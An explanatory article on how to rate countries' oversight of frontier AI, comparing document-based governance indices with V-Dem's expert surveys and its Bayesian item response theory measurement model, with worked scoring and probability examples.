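# Rating national oversight of frontier AI with expert judgments and latent-variable models

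## What does it mean to rate a country's oversight of frontier AI?

Rating a country's oversight of frontier AI means scoring how well its government monitors and constrains the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Political scientists have rated democracy in a similar way for decades. One of the largest such projects, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), asks several experts on each country to score things that nobody can look up, such as how far a parliament checks the government in practice. A statistical model then combines the scores and estimates how uncertain the result is. It is unclear whether this method would work for AI, because the subject is newer, fewer countries have much oversight to rate, and the disasters that oversight is meant to prevent have not happened.

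### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk, oversight regime

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model that counted in 2024 may not count now. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a comparison of 24 countries by an international body based in Beijing, uses a slightly wider definition that also includes models that lead in a single specialised domain, as well as agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help) and robots built on frontier models. The definition deliberately sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. That is sensible in a field that changes monthly, but it makes it harder to compare years, because the same question about "frontier AI" refers to different systems in 2024 and 2026.

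Catastrophic risk is the risk of rare events that do very large and possibly irreversible harm. The World Internet Conference lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities as the main sources, and separates them from harms that are already common, such as fraud and disinformation. A rating should separate them too, because a government that deals with deepfake fraud every week may become good at it through practice while having no way of noticing a model that could help someone attack a power grid. A scale that mixed the two would raise that government's score for handling fraud and hide its inability to detect the more dangerous model.

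An oversight regime is the set of laws, agencies, practices and commitments through which a jurisdiction monitors and constrains frontier AI developers. The term is "jurisdiction" rather than "country" because one of the main statutes is an EU law that binds member states directly. Commitments include promises that no law backs, such as those developers made about safety assessments and capability thresholds at the 2024 Seoul summit. How careful the developers themselves are is a separate matter, since a country can oversee a cautious company badly.

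National oversight regimes differ in kind as well as in strength. The EU has a comprehensive AI statute. China has issued separate rules for generative AI services, labelling synthetic content, human-like interaction and AI agents. In the United States, the federal government has set out its agencies' responsibilities in memoranda, and a federal centre has started work on standards for AI agents. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models and published findings on more than 30 of them in December 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Rating these regimes requires deciding, for example, whether a statute with few inspectors provides better oversight than a well-staffed laboratory with no statute behind it. A list of policy instruments is not enough to decide this.

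### Why compare countries at all

One reason to rate countries' oversight is the potential for catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that on current trajectories 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The exact figure deserves little weight because these are opinions about unprecedented events, but people who hold such opinions will want to know which governments are ready.

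Governments are also likely to use their powers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. On June 12, 2026, shortly after that survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A rater who scored the United States only on its AI statutes could easily have missed the power behind that directive.

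A regulator deciding whether to rely on safety tests from abroad also wants to know how good the foreign tester is. Researchers studying which arrangements work need a measure that is comparable across countries and years. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) makes a related case for a taxonomy, a scheme that sorts AI regulation into types. It argues that because the rules are fragmented and governments keep revoking them, a stable common vocabulary helps countries coordinate. A rating goes further than a taxonomy because it places one regime above another on some quality, and whoever produces the rating must define that quality.

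### Why oversight is a latent variable

Anyone can look up whether a jurisdiction has an AI statute, what it requires of developers and when it took effect. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models, for instance, apply from August 2, 2025. But no document shows whether the responsible agency would learn in time to act if a developer trained a model that could walk a novice through making a pathogen. That depends on whether the agency employs people who can interpret test results, how candid the company is, and whether a worried engineer knows whom to call and expects the agency to act on the call. Budget lines, published evaluations and hotlines are evidence of the agency's ability to find out, but they can mislead.

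Statisticians call a quantity like this a latent variable, meaning that they cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from things they can observe. An examiner likewise infers a pupil's grasp of algebra from answers to particular questions.

Lindberg and Medzihorsky (2020), in *Data for Politics*, explain why counting observable events does not solve this problem for democracy. The number of journalists a government harasses each year will usually be zero in Sweden, but also in North Korea, where journalists dare not write anything that would provoke harassment. An increase would be bad news in Sweden and probably good news in North Korea. The useful question is how likely a government would be to harass a journalist who did criticise it, and Lindberg and Medzihorsky hold that country experts can judge this reliably.

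Rating AI oversight seems to raise the same problem. An agency that has never suspended a model may be dealing with careful developers, or it may not know what they are doing. A jump in reported incidents may mean more danger or a better reporting channel. The useful question is again how likely the state would be to find out, and be able to stop the release, if a developer had a dangerous model. But experts on AI oversight have very few past cases to reason from, and none for catastrophic risk itself, whereas experts on press freedom can draw on the harassment of many journalists in many countries.

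### Two routes to a score

There are two established ways to score a regime. Document-based scoring awards points for what published laws, strategies and reports contain. In expert coding, people who know a case place it on a written scale.

The choice between them is partly a choice about which side of a regime to measure. Political scientists distinguish what the rules say (de jure) from what happens in practice (de facto). Lindberg and Medzihorsky point out that most countries, including North Korea, now have an elected legislature with the formal power to hold the executive to account. On paper, North Korea's legislature is the equal of Sweden's. V-Dem therefore has its own staff record facts about the rules and asks experts about practice. When it measures both for the same thing, its indices rest mainly on the de facto measures, according to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring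 and colleagues, 2026).

Documents record some practice as well as rules. Regulators publish fines, audits and enforcement decisions, and a careful scorer can require such evidence before giving credit for implementation, as the World Internet Conference does. Experts can also report what a law says, but they are most useful for practice that is unrecorded or unpublished, such as confidential test results or a warning that an official received and did not act on. A second reader can check a document-based score by opening the same page, but can't check an expert's impression that way, and experts who all read the same newspapers may share the same wrong impression.

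The Digital Society Project is a working example of expert coding of a regulator, using V-Dem's experts and model to rate the politics of the internet. The *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (2026) by Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues includes an item on whether a government has the staff and resources to enforce its existing law on internet content. Experts pick one of five answers, which range from almost all online activity being beyond the state's reach to the state being able to regulate all of it. The survey also rates a government's power separately from its use of that power, with one item on whether it could block websites if it decided to and another on how often it blocks political content. A regulator of frontier AI can likewise have powers it never uses, or influence without any formal power.

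### V-Dem and where its method comes from

V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg, measures more than 600 attributes of democracy. Its dataset covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025 and draws on over 4,200 scholars and other country experts, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*. V-Dem typically has five experts score each country-year (one country in one year). About 85% of the experts are academics, and roughly two thirds are citizens or residents of the country they rate. V-Dem's model treats each expert's score as an imperfect measure of a hidden true level, and also estimates how reliable each expert is and how strictly each one reads the scale.

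The model produces a best estimate with a credible interval, the range that has a stated probability of containing the true value under the model. For 2025, V-Dem put the United States at 0.57 on its Liberal Democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, with a 68% interval from 0.51 to 0.62. The 2024 estimate was 0.75, so the fall in one year was larger than the width of the interval. A reader could not judge from the two estimates alone whether the change was real.

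The founders expected to need two or three years, a few research assistants, Excel and less than a million dollars. According to Lindberg and Medzihorsky, the project cost over $4.5 million between 2010 and 2016, and about a million dollars a year to run after that.

The statistical idea is older than V-Dem. Through the 1990s and 2000s, researchers usually treated scores from ready-made democracy scales such as Polity as exact. In *Democracy as a Latent Variable*, Treier and Jackman (2008) modeled democracy as the hidden quantity behind Polity's component indicators and estimated how much noise the scale contained. There was enough noise to change results when researchers used democracy to explain other outcomes across countries. Treier and Jackman concluded that many of their colleagues had been "overly sanguine" about the scale.

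In the same year, Clinton and Lewis (2008) applied the approach to government agencies. *Expert Opinion, Agency Characteristics, and Agency Preferences* estimated the political leanings of 82 US executive agencies, for which no good measure existed. It used a small survey from 2006, described in the *Codebook for the Clinton-Lewis PA data* (2018). Clinton and Lewis wrote to 37 academics, journalists and think-tank staff, and 23 replied. Each respondent rated every agency as slanting liberal, slanting conservative or neither consistently, or answered "don't know". A model for multiple raters then combined the answers. Of the earlier studies, this one looks most like an AI oversight rating, because a small pool of experts rated agencies they knew. It covered only one country, though, so its experts never had to make their standards agree across borders.

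*Democratic Compromise* (Pemstein, Meserve and Melton, 2010) applied the idea to whole ratings. It treated ten existing democracy scales as raters of the same countries and merged them into the Unified Democracy Scores. For every country-year, the merged score is at least as reliable as the best of the ten scales and comes with an estimate of its uncertainty. Pemstein later helped build V-Dem's model, which instead uses judgments that V-Dem collects from individual experts. The Unified Democracy Scores stop at 2012, according to the Quality of Government Institute's *Unified Democracy Scores* page. Because nobody maintains them, Marquez's *Replicating and extending the UD scores* offers software to extend them.

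Merging existing AI scales would require no new experts, but it works only if the scales measure the same thing. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) names five national AI indices and studies and notes that some emphasise innovation and investment while others look at ethics, governance or skills. Averaging them would measure something like general enthusiasm for AI policy. A rating of frontier oversight would have to start from new expert judgments, as V-Dem did.

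*Rival Strategies of Validation* (Seawright and Collier, 2014) counts latent-variable modelling as one of four traditions for checking whether a measure of democracy is valid.

### Has anyone done it for AI?

Searches of preprints and the wider web up to early December 2026 found no published rating of frontier AI oversight that applies a latent-variable model to expert scores, though an obscure or unpublished attempt may exist.

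The World Internet Conference's comparison is the closest existing work in subject. It uses public documents to sort 24 countries into five tiers on each of 22 indicators, and deliberately gives no totals or ranking. The survey by Mechkova and colleagues is the closest in method. It has the right kind of experts, the right model and a question about regulatory capacity, but no question about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also uses expert judges and is concerned with catastrophic risk, but its panel of AI researchers and governance specialists assesses eight AI companies, not the governments that oversee them.

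## What do ratings built from documents show?

Nearly all existing ratings of countries' AI governance rely on documents. Of these, only the World Internet Conference's comparison, which gives no totals, is mainly about frontier AI. Several others cover AI safety to some extent, and their scoring rules show what can go wrong when points are used to measure oversight.

### How the Global Index on Responsible AI works

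The Global Index on Responsible AI is a good worked example because its makers publish their scoring rules, data and code. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa, runs the index, and the 2026 edition covers 135 countries and territories. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

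They begin by deciding what "responsible AI" includes. Their conceptual framework comes from human rights law and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and has five dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. Within each dimension they look at government policy, the activity of civil society organisations, and background conditions such as the rule of law. This gives 38 indicators: 17 on policy, 5 on civil society, 15 on background conditions, and one on governments' own harmful uses of AI.

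Researchers in each country fill in a survey of up to 382 questions and must support every answer with a public source, in any language. For the 2026 edition, they assessed activity between November 2023 and September 2025, covering 376 laws, policies and other frameworks, 828 government initiatives and 615 civil society initiatives. The 15 background indicators come from existing datasets and include two V-Dem indices, so this document-based index contains some expert coding.

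A coordinator or regional supervisor checks each submission for gaps, a global reviewer then compares the coding with the sources, and a central team looks for inconsistencies across countries. Reviewers can send a questionnaire back several times. The team archives the sources so that outsiders can check them.

Then the team turns the answers into points. A country can earn up to 22 points on each policy indicator, such as children's rights or safety and security. Up to 16 are for the framework, meaning the law, policy or guideline that covers the topic, and up to 6 are for government initiatives on the topic, at 2 points each. The type of document matters most to the framework score, with 12 points for a binding law, 7 for a guideline and 1 for a draft. The other four points depend on whether the document applies across sectors, whether the government consulted outsiders, whether the text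 provides for implementation and monitoring, and how many of the indicator's themes it covers. An exemption for defence and security cuts the framework score by a tenth.

Suppose a country has one binding law on a topic, which earns 12 points. The law also applies across sectors (1 point), followed a consultation (1), names an implementing body but no monitoring arrangements (0.5), and covers three of four themes (0.75), which brings the total to 15.25. Two initiatives add 4, for a total of 19.25 out of 22, or 87.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the law exempted defence and security, the score would be about 81.

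The team puts every indicator on the same scale, a step called normalisation. For policy indicators, it divides each score by the maximum possible score. For the background data, it gives the best country in the sample 100 and the worst 0, so a country's score on these data depends partly on which other countries are in the sample. Where a country has no data, the team usually uses the average for countries of similar income in the same region.

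The final score is a weighted sum. Within each dimension, policy counts for 60%, civil society for 10% and background conditions for 30%, and the five dimensions count equally. The weights date from the first edition, when the core team divided 100 points among the pillars based on its own judgment of their relevance and data quality.

Finally, the team applies a penalty if researchers found credible evidence that the government uses AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights or democracy. These uses fall into seven categories, including social scoring, biometric surveillance and AI-driven cyberattacks. One documented case reduces the total by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9%, and four or more by 10%. Researchers found cases in 35 countries. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) accept in *Global Index on Responsible AI* that a country engaged in serious violations may still score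 relatively well.

### What earns points

Under these rules, a non-binding policy earns at least 10 points for its type and a binding law earns 12, so legal force makes little difference to the score. A non-binding policy that covered all 17 topics and got full marks for everything else would earn a country about 38 points out of 100, even if the country did nothing to implement it, while the average country's total is about 35. Few governments could write a document that thorough, and most countries' frameworks cover far fewer topics.

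The score for initiatives has a similar problem, because it depends on how many there are and not on what they do. An independent oversight body earns the same 2 points as a training workshop. This matters because governments mostly offer workshops. Of the 104 countries with some active framework, Adams and colleagues found training courses or workshops in 70, independent oversight bodies in 28, and monitoring and evaluation systems in 22.

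Oddly, the rules can also lower a country's score when it has more than one document. If a researcher records two frameworks for a topic, the framework score is the average of the two. A country with a perfect law gets 16 points, but if the researcher also records a guideline, which can earn at most 9, the score drops to 12.5 or lower.

Frontier AI counts for very little in the index's total score. The closest indicator, safety and security, is one of four policy indicators in one of five dimensions, so it makes up 3% of the score before the penalty (a fifth of 60%, divided by four). The share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources has the same weight. The index also leaves out how AI companies behave, which a frontier regulator would need to know.

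Adeleke and colleagues write that their index "does not directly assess the effectiveness" of the measures it counts. Adams and colleagues did look for evidence of implementation, and found it in only 55% of cases where a framework covered a topic (45% in the Global South). But evidence that an agency ran a programme does not show that the agency would catch a dangerous model.

### How much do the arbitrary choices matter?

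Building an index like this requires choosing weights, a way of normalising and a way of adding up, and no fact determines these choices. The usual test is to recalculate the ranking under many plausible alternatives and see how far countries move. Adeleke and colleagues report an audit with 47 versions of the index, which differ in how they normalise the data, in whether the weights are the index's own, equal or random, and in how they average the pillars. A few use only the order of countries, not the size of the gaps between them.

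The top and bottom of the ranking held up well, and the middle did not. Even among the linear versions, which are the most like the original, about a third of countries moved by more than 10 places. The team publishes an interval for each country, and some of these are wide:

| Country | Rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6 to 11 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
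| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
| Belarus | 111 | 102 to 131 |

These intervals are narrower than they would be if they used all 47 versions. The team calculated them from 15 linear versions, which left out the geometric averages, and dropped each country's highest and lowest rank. Using geometric averages changed the ranking more than almost anything else. Many countries have zeros, and an arithmetic average lets a high score in one area make up for a zero in another, which a geometric average largely prevents.

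Adeleke and colleagues defend the arithmetic average by arguing that AI governance is new and most countries' records are uneven. That is reasonable for a broad index but harder to defend for catastrophic risk, where the parts of an oversight regime depend on each other. Public AI literacy, for example, can't make up for an agency's lack of power to act. Suppose an agency has a 90% chance of noticing a dangerous model but only a 10% chance of being able to stop its release. The arithmetic average is 50%, but the chance that the agency both notices the model and can stop its release is 9% if the two are independent.

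The audit also tests only the arithmetic and takes the coded evidence as given. None of the 47 versions would show that a researcher missed a law, or that two researchers would have disagreed about whether a strategy "partially" covers a theme. So unlike V-Dem's credible interval for the United States, the interval for China does not reflect disagreement among experts about the facts.

Changes of method between editions cause more trouble. The United States ranked 5th of 138 countries in the first edition and 27th of 135 in the second, but the team had changed the dimensions, the indicators and the scoring. Readers could easily mistake the drop for a collapse in American governance, and Adeleke and colleagues advise against comparing total scores across editions. This is a serious weakness in a rating that is supposed to track countries over time.

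### Indices closer to catastrophic risk

The most relevant existing index is probably the *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which a group of research institutes in Beijing published that February. It rates 40 countries on six pillars: the governance environment, national AI safety institutions, governance instruments, research, international participation, and "existential safety preemption", meaning plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival. The United States scored highest, with 76.0 out of 100, then the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. The report gives the source for each pillar but not its weight, which makes the totals hard to reproduce.

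The existential-safety pillar is the only one specifically about catastrophe. Government planning makes up 60% of its score, and every government scores zero on that part because Zeng and colleagues found no relevant plans anywhere. The other 40% comes from the grades the Future of Life Institute gave AI companies' existential-safety strategies in its 2024 index. Those grades cover companies in only three of the 40 countries. Anthropic got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, OpenAI a D-, and xAI, Meta and China's Zhipu AI each got an F.

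The 37 countries without a graded company therefore score zero on the pillar whatever their governments do. Britain's score depends on Google DeepMind's strategy, not on the British government's work. If DeepMind moved its headquarters to Paris, France would presumably get the credit instead. The government component does at least record that the researchers looked for government plans in 40 countries and found none, but it can't distinguish between governments when all of them score zero.

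The other pillars mix catastrophic risk with ordinary digital security. The list of safety laws consists mostly of cybersecurity statutes and bills, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. The list of national AI safety institutions includes Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, and the source is a government announcement about new tools against cybercrime. Argentina came 13th, just ahead of Italy. In the governance environment pillar, countries score lower the more AI incidents they have, so a country could lose points for better incident reporting.

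The same group's main product is the AGILE Index. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators. Its premise is that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development, so one of its four pillars measures research, infrastructure and industry. Another pillar, "governance effectiveness", includes public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers and the openness of models, none of which shows whether a regulator can do its job.

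China overtook the United States in that edition, mainly because the US government had repealed Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order on AI safety. The repeal removed real obligations, but a list of AI laws would still leave out the export-control powers behind the June 2026 directive.

The OECD.AI Index (OECD, 2026), published in February 2026, measures national AI capabilities and progress in carrying out the OECD's recommendation on AI. According to Adeleke and colleagues, it covers policy environments, infrastructure, research, jobs and skills, and international cooperation. These categories are sensible for a government that wants to benefit from AI, but there is no separate category for frontier risk.

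### Scoring laws against risks

Another approach is to start from the risks and check which documents address them. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance instruments on 29 kinds of risk, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and companies' own safety policies among the instruments. An instrument got 0 if it did not address a risk, 1 if it only mentioned the risk, 2 if it contained specific provisions, and 3 if it backed those provisions with enforcement such as audits or penalties.

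The average score over all 609 combinations was 0.64. After Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, 58% of the scores were 0, 30% were 1, and 2% were 3. Alignment and control, the category closest to frontier safety, had the highest average at 1.04. Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on that category and the EU AI Act scored 1.3.

The average is less informative than it seems, because nobody expects a declaration on one subject to cover all 29 risks, and adding a narrow but excellent law could lower the mean. For a country, it matters more whether at least one instrument that applies there addresses each risk. Readers could check this in Franklin's table if the instruments were sorted by jurisdiction. The scores also come from a single person, and a 3 means only that enforcement provisions exist on paper. Still, this design has an advantage over the national indices because a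 zero for a risk such as deceptive AI systems isn't hidden in a total.

The AI Regulation Map has the widest coverage, with 196 countries scored from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Ria, a software engineer in Chile, built it, and a language model does the research each month. Three of the dimensions (regulation status, the range of policy tools, and enforcement) make up a maturity index. A score of 5 means the level of the two or three most advanced jurisdictions at the time, so a country that changes nothing can see its score fall when others pass stronger laws.

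The map's top score follows the leading governments rather than the technology, so if those governments weakened their laws, every other country's score could go up while oversight got worse. There is a case for a top score that changes over time, because rules that were adequate for the models of 2024 may not be adequate now. A better scale would describe what each level of oversight can do about the most capable models of the year, and leave the top level empty if no country reaches it.

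### Do the indices agree?

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared seven prominent AI indices and found that they often disagree. Among the first five, the average correlation between pairs was 0.47 (on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship). With newer indices added, the average fell to 0.33. A correlation of 0.47 means that one index accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. The pairs range from near-duplicates to opposites:

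| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights (government readiness) and IMF (preparedness) | 0.93 |
| Tortoise Media (AI capacity) and Stanford (AI vibrancy) | 0.88 |
| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 |
| Stanford and IMF | 0.32 |
| Tortoise Media and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford | -0.44 |

These indices measure different things, so low correlations between them don't show that most are wrong. Stanford's measures things like research output and notable models, while the Global Index on Responsible AI (first edition) measures protections for rights. A country can do well on one and badly on the other.

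Stanford also covers only 36 countries, mostly rich or large ones, while Oxford Insights covers 183. Two indices that both separate rich states from very poor ones will correlate strongly across the whole world but much less within a small group of leading countries. Levy Yeyati warns that correlations from samples of different sizes are not directly comparable.

The Oxford Insights and IMF ratings agree at 0.93, perhaps partly because both reflect general wealth and state capacity, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. Levy Yeyati found that income per person and whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean explained 39% of the variation in the Oxford scores and 43% in the IMF's.

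Comparing only the parts of indices meant to measure the same thing is more informative. The Oxford Insights and IMF governance scores correlate at 0.85, and both correlate above 0.7 with the government-frameworks score in the Global Index on Responsible AI. But AGILE's governance-instruments pillar correlates at only 0.15 with the Oxford score and 0.27 with the frameworks score, although all four are supposed to reflect a country's rules and policies. Differences in samples and dates explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, so the choice of documents and points seems to matter even when the subject is supposedly the same.

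A high ranking on AI governance means little without the name of the index. AGILE ranked China first and the United States second in 2025, and another Chinese index reversed the order a year later, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). Neither country is in the top 25 of the Global Index on Responsible AI.

### What documents are good for, and the objections

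The best argument for scoring documents is that anyone can check the result. A government that thinks its score is too low can point to a law the researchers missed, and a critic can change the weights and rerun the calculation. But only the calculation is fully repeatable, because two people may not find the same documents or agree on what counts as partial coverage. Repeating the process also won't correct a scale that gives points for the wrong things.

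Ratings built from documents can also cost less than expert ratings. Ria's map is a one-person project, and *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify more than 950 documents. V-Dem costs about a million dollars a year. But careful document scoring isn't especially cheap. The Global Index on Responsible AI needed more than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators.

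The most familiar objection is that documents record rules and not practice. Written rules still matter because a law usually has to exist on paper before it can be enforced, but for frontier AI much of what happens after a law passes leaves no public record.

That leads to a bias towards states that publish a lot. Levy Yeyati argues that indices underrate countries whose work appears mainly in Spanish or Portuguese. The Global Index on Responsible AI reduces this problem by using local researchers who read sources in the original language, but they can't read documents that a government never releases. The bias can also favour closed states. The penalty for harmful government uses of AI depends on journalists and civil society groups being able to uncover them, so a closed state may escape it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that their cases come from a wide range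 of countries, including Belarus, China and Myanmar as well as Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. This shows that researchers can find abuses in closed states, but not that they find them as often as in open ones.

The weights are the easiest part of these ratings to criticize. No one can show that policy should count for 60% and not 50%, and the Global Index on Responsible AI chose not to give one largely redundant indicator less weight, partly to keep the index easy to explain. Robustness tests show how much such choices matter, and publishing the separate scores lets readers apply their own weights. The World Internet Conference avoids the problem by declining to calculate totals. Expert coding would not remove it, because anyone who turned experts' answers on monitoring, enforcement and expertise into one number would still have to decide how to combine them.

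The remaining worry is that governments will write documents to score well on the index. Levy Yeyati calls this "invest for the index" and gives examples. Saudi Arabia's data and AI strategy includes a target of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. Several Latin American governments have published national strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in readiness indices, even with almost no budget to carry them out. Governments and the press notice the results. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* presents the country's place in the Global Index for AI Safety as recognition of major strides, though its score was 43.9 out of 100.

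The evidence that indices cause this behaviour is thin. Levy Yeyati describes the Latin American cases as anecdotal, and governments have other reasons to publish strategies, such as attracting investors. Chasing a score can also do good, for example if a country creates an independent inspectorate to move up a ranking. The danger depends on how easily a country can earn points without improving oversight. Under rules like those described above, publishing a policy document or running a few workshops is much easier than building a regulator with skilled staff. A scorer could make gaming harder by giving most of the points for things that are hard to fake, such as completed inspections, published test results or releases that an agency delayed. Few countries would have any of these for frontier AI.

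## How does V-Dem turn expert judgments into a score with an error bar?

V-Dem's intervals reflect differences between experts, unlike those of the Global Index on Responsible AI. A statistical model uses the pattern in the experts' answers across all countries and years to estimate the true level and how far off that estimate could be.

Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, a working paper that V-Dem revises every year. It is an item response theory (IRT) model, a type used in educational testing to estimate each pupil's ability while allowing for differences in how hard the questions are. V-Dem's model estimates each country's level on a single question while allowing for differences in how strict and careful the experts are.

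As an invented example, experts might answer this question about frontier AI: "If a developer trained a dangerous model, would the responsible agency find out in time to act?" They would choose 0 (almost certainly not), 1 (probably not), 2 (about as likely as not), 3 (probably) or 4 (almost certainly).

### How an expert arrives at an answer

The model assumes that the country has a true level, z, on a continuous scale. Zero is roughly the average of all the country-years in the data, and V-Dem's estimates usually fall between -5 and 5. An expert sees only evidence of z, so their perception is z plus some error, e.

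The expert then has to fit this perception into one of five answers. The model assumes that each expert has four personal thresholds on the latent scale. A perception below the lowest threshold leads to the answer 0, one between the lowest and the next leads to 1, and one above the highest leads to 4. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that an expert picks category k is

P(category k) = F(γₖ − βz) − F(γₖ₋₁ − βz)

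| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | The true level of the country in that year |
| e | The expert's error in perceiving z |
| σ | The typical size of this expert's errors (their standard deviation) |
| β | 1/σ, the expert's reliability, also called discrimination |
| τₖ | The threshold on the latent scale between category k and the next one up |
| γₖ | τₖ/σ, the same threshold in units of the expert's typical error |
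| K | The number of categories, which is 5 for this item |
| F | The cumulative normal distribution, so F(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is no greater than x |

The lowest category has no floor and the highest has no ceiling, so γ₀ is minus infinity and γ₅ is plus infinity.

The formula above follows from the thresholds. A perception falls below a threshold τ when the error is smaller than τ − z, which happens with probability F((τ − z)/σ). The probability that a perception lands in a category is the probability that it falls below the category's upper threshold minus the probability that it falls below the lower one. Writing β for 1/σ and γ for τ/σ then gives the formula.

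Suppose the country's true level is 0.75, and an expert with β = 1 has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Answers are numbered from 0 and categories from 1, so the answer 3 is the fourth category. Its probability is F(1.5 − 0.75) − F(0.5 − 0.75) = F(0.75) − F(−0.25) = 0.77 − 0.40 = 0.37. That makes 3 the most likely answer, but the expert will give a different answer 63% of the time.

The table compares this typical expert with two others rating the same country. The strict expert is equally reliable, but each threshold is 0.5 higher. The noisy expert has the same thresholds τ as the typical one but makes errors twice as large, so β = 0.5.

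| Expert | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Strict | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Noisy | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The strict expert is most likely to answer 2, with a probability of 0.37. The strict and typical experts may agree entirely about the agency and differ only about how sure one must be before saying "probably". V-Dem gives a similar example in a 2018 policy brief, where one expert's "somewhat" is another's "weakly". Systematic differences in how experts apply the same scale to the same situation are called differential item functioning.

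The noisy expert is poorly informed or careless. This expert's most likely answer is 4, even though the true level is in the range for 3, because all large upward errors fall in the top category. The noisy expert also answers 0 about one time in eight, which the typical expert almost never does.

### What goes wrong with the mean

Averaging the five scores assumes that all the experts are equally expert and read the scale in the same way, as Marquardt and Pemstein (2017) point out in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*. Most expert surveys in political science still report averages.

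In the example, typical experts would give this country an average score of 2.71, and strict experts would give it 2.24. If typical experts rated one country and strict experts rated another, two equally good regimes would appear nearly half a point apart. Recruiting more experts of the same kind wouldn't remove the gap, because the averages would only get closer to 2.71 and 2.24.

If the thresholds are known, a model can correct for this. Suppose all five experts on a country answer 2. If they have the typical thresholds, the value of z that best fits their answers is 0, the middle of the range from -0.5 to 0.5. If they are all strict, the best-fitting value is 0.5.

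Averaging also treats the steps between answers as equal. Moving from "almost certainly not" to "probably not" may take a much smaller improvement in oversight than moving from "probably" to "almost certainly". The model can allow for this because its thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced.

In simulations, Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) found that IRT models beat averages when experts differ in reliability and in how they use the scale, but in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (2021) they found that averages do about as well when experts make few errors.

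### How the model learns who is strict and who is careless

The model estimates each expert's thresholds and reliability from the scores, along with the level of every country in every year.

Suppose three experts score the same country over three years. The first gives 1, 2 and 3, and the second gives 0, 1 and 2. Their scores never match but rise together, so both are probably following the same changes and the second is stricter. The third gives 2, 0 and 3, which fits neither of the others, so the model will tend to estimate a low reliability (β) for this expert.

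Marquardt and Pemstein distinguish agreement, where experts give the same score, from reliability, where their scores rise and fall together across cases even if some experts score higher than others. A survey in which each expert rates one country once can measure only agreement. Estimating reliability requires each expert to rate several cases, many of them in common with other experts. For AI oversight, this is a reason to ask the same experts about several years, not only the current one.

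The model has no outside record of which experts were right, so it rates experts as more reliable when their answers move with the others'. This is a problem for a secretive subject. Suppose one expert knows that an agency received a warning about a model and ignored it, and so answers 1 while the other four answer 3. If that happens repeatedly, the model will rate the expert with the best information as the least reliable. Coppedge and colleagues regard giving less weight to divergent experts as an advantage, and it usually is when the divergence comes from carelessness.

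After each V-Dem update, an algorithm compares every expert's new scores with those expected from that expert's earlier behaviour and from colleagues' scores. Staff then examine the most extreme cases. In ten years, V-Dem has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen out of 5,000 experts, and it keeps the original scores on file.

### What the model assumes before it sees any scores

The model is Bayesian. It starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown quantity (a prior) and updates that range using the scores. The priors would hardly matter with hundreds of scores for each expert, but V-Dem has sparse data because most experts rate only one country, and a rating of AI oversight would have even less.

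The prior for reliability is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, cut off at zero. The cut-off assumes that no expert tends to give higher scores to worse countries or, as Pemstein and colleagues put it, that the experts know "which direction is up". Without the cut-off, the model could fit the scores equally well with the scale reversed, so that reliabilities were negative and the worst countries ranked highest.

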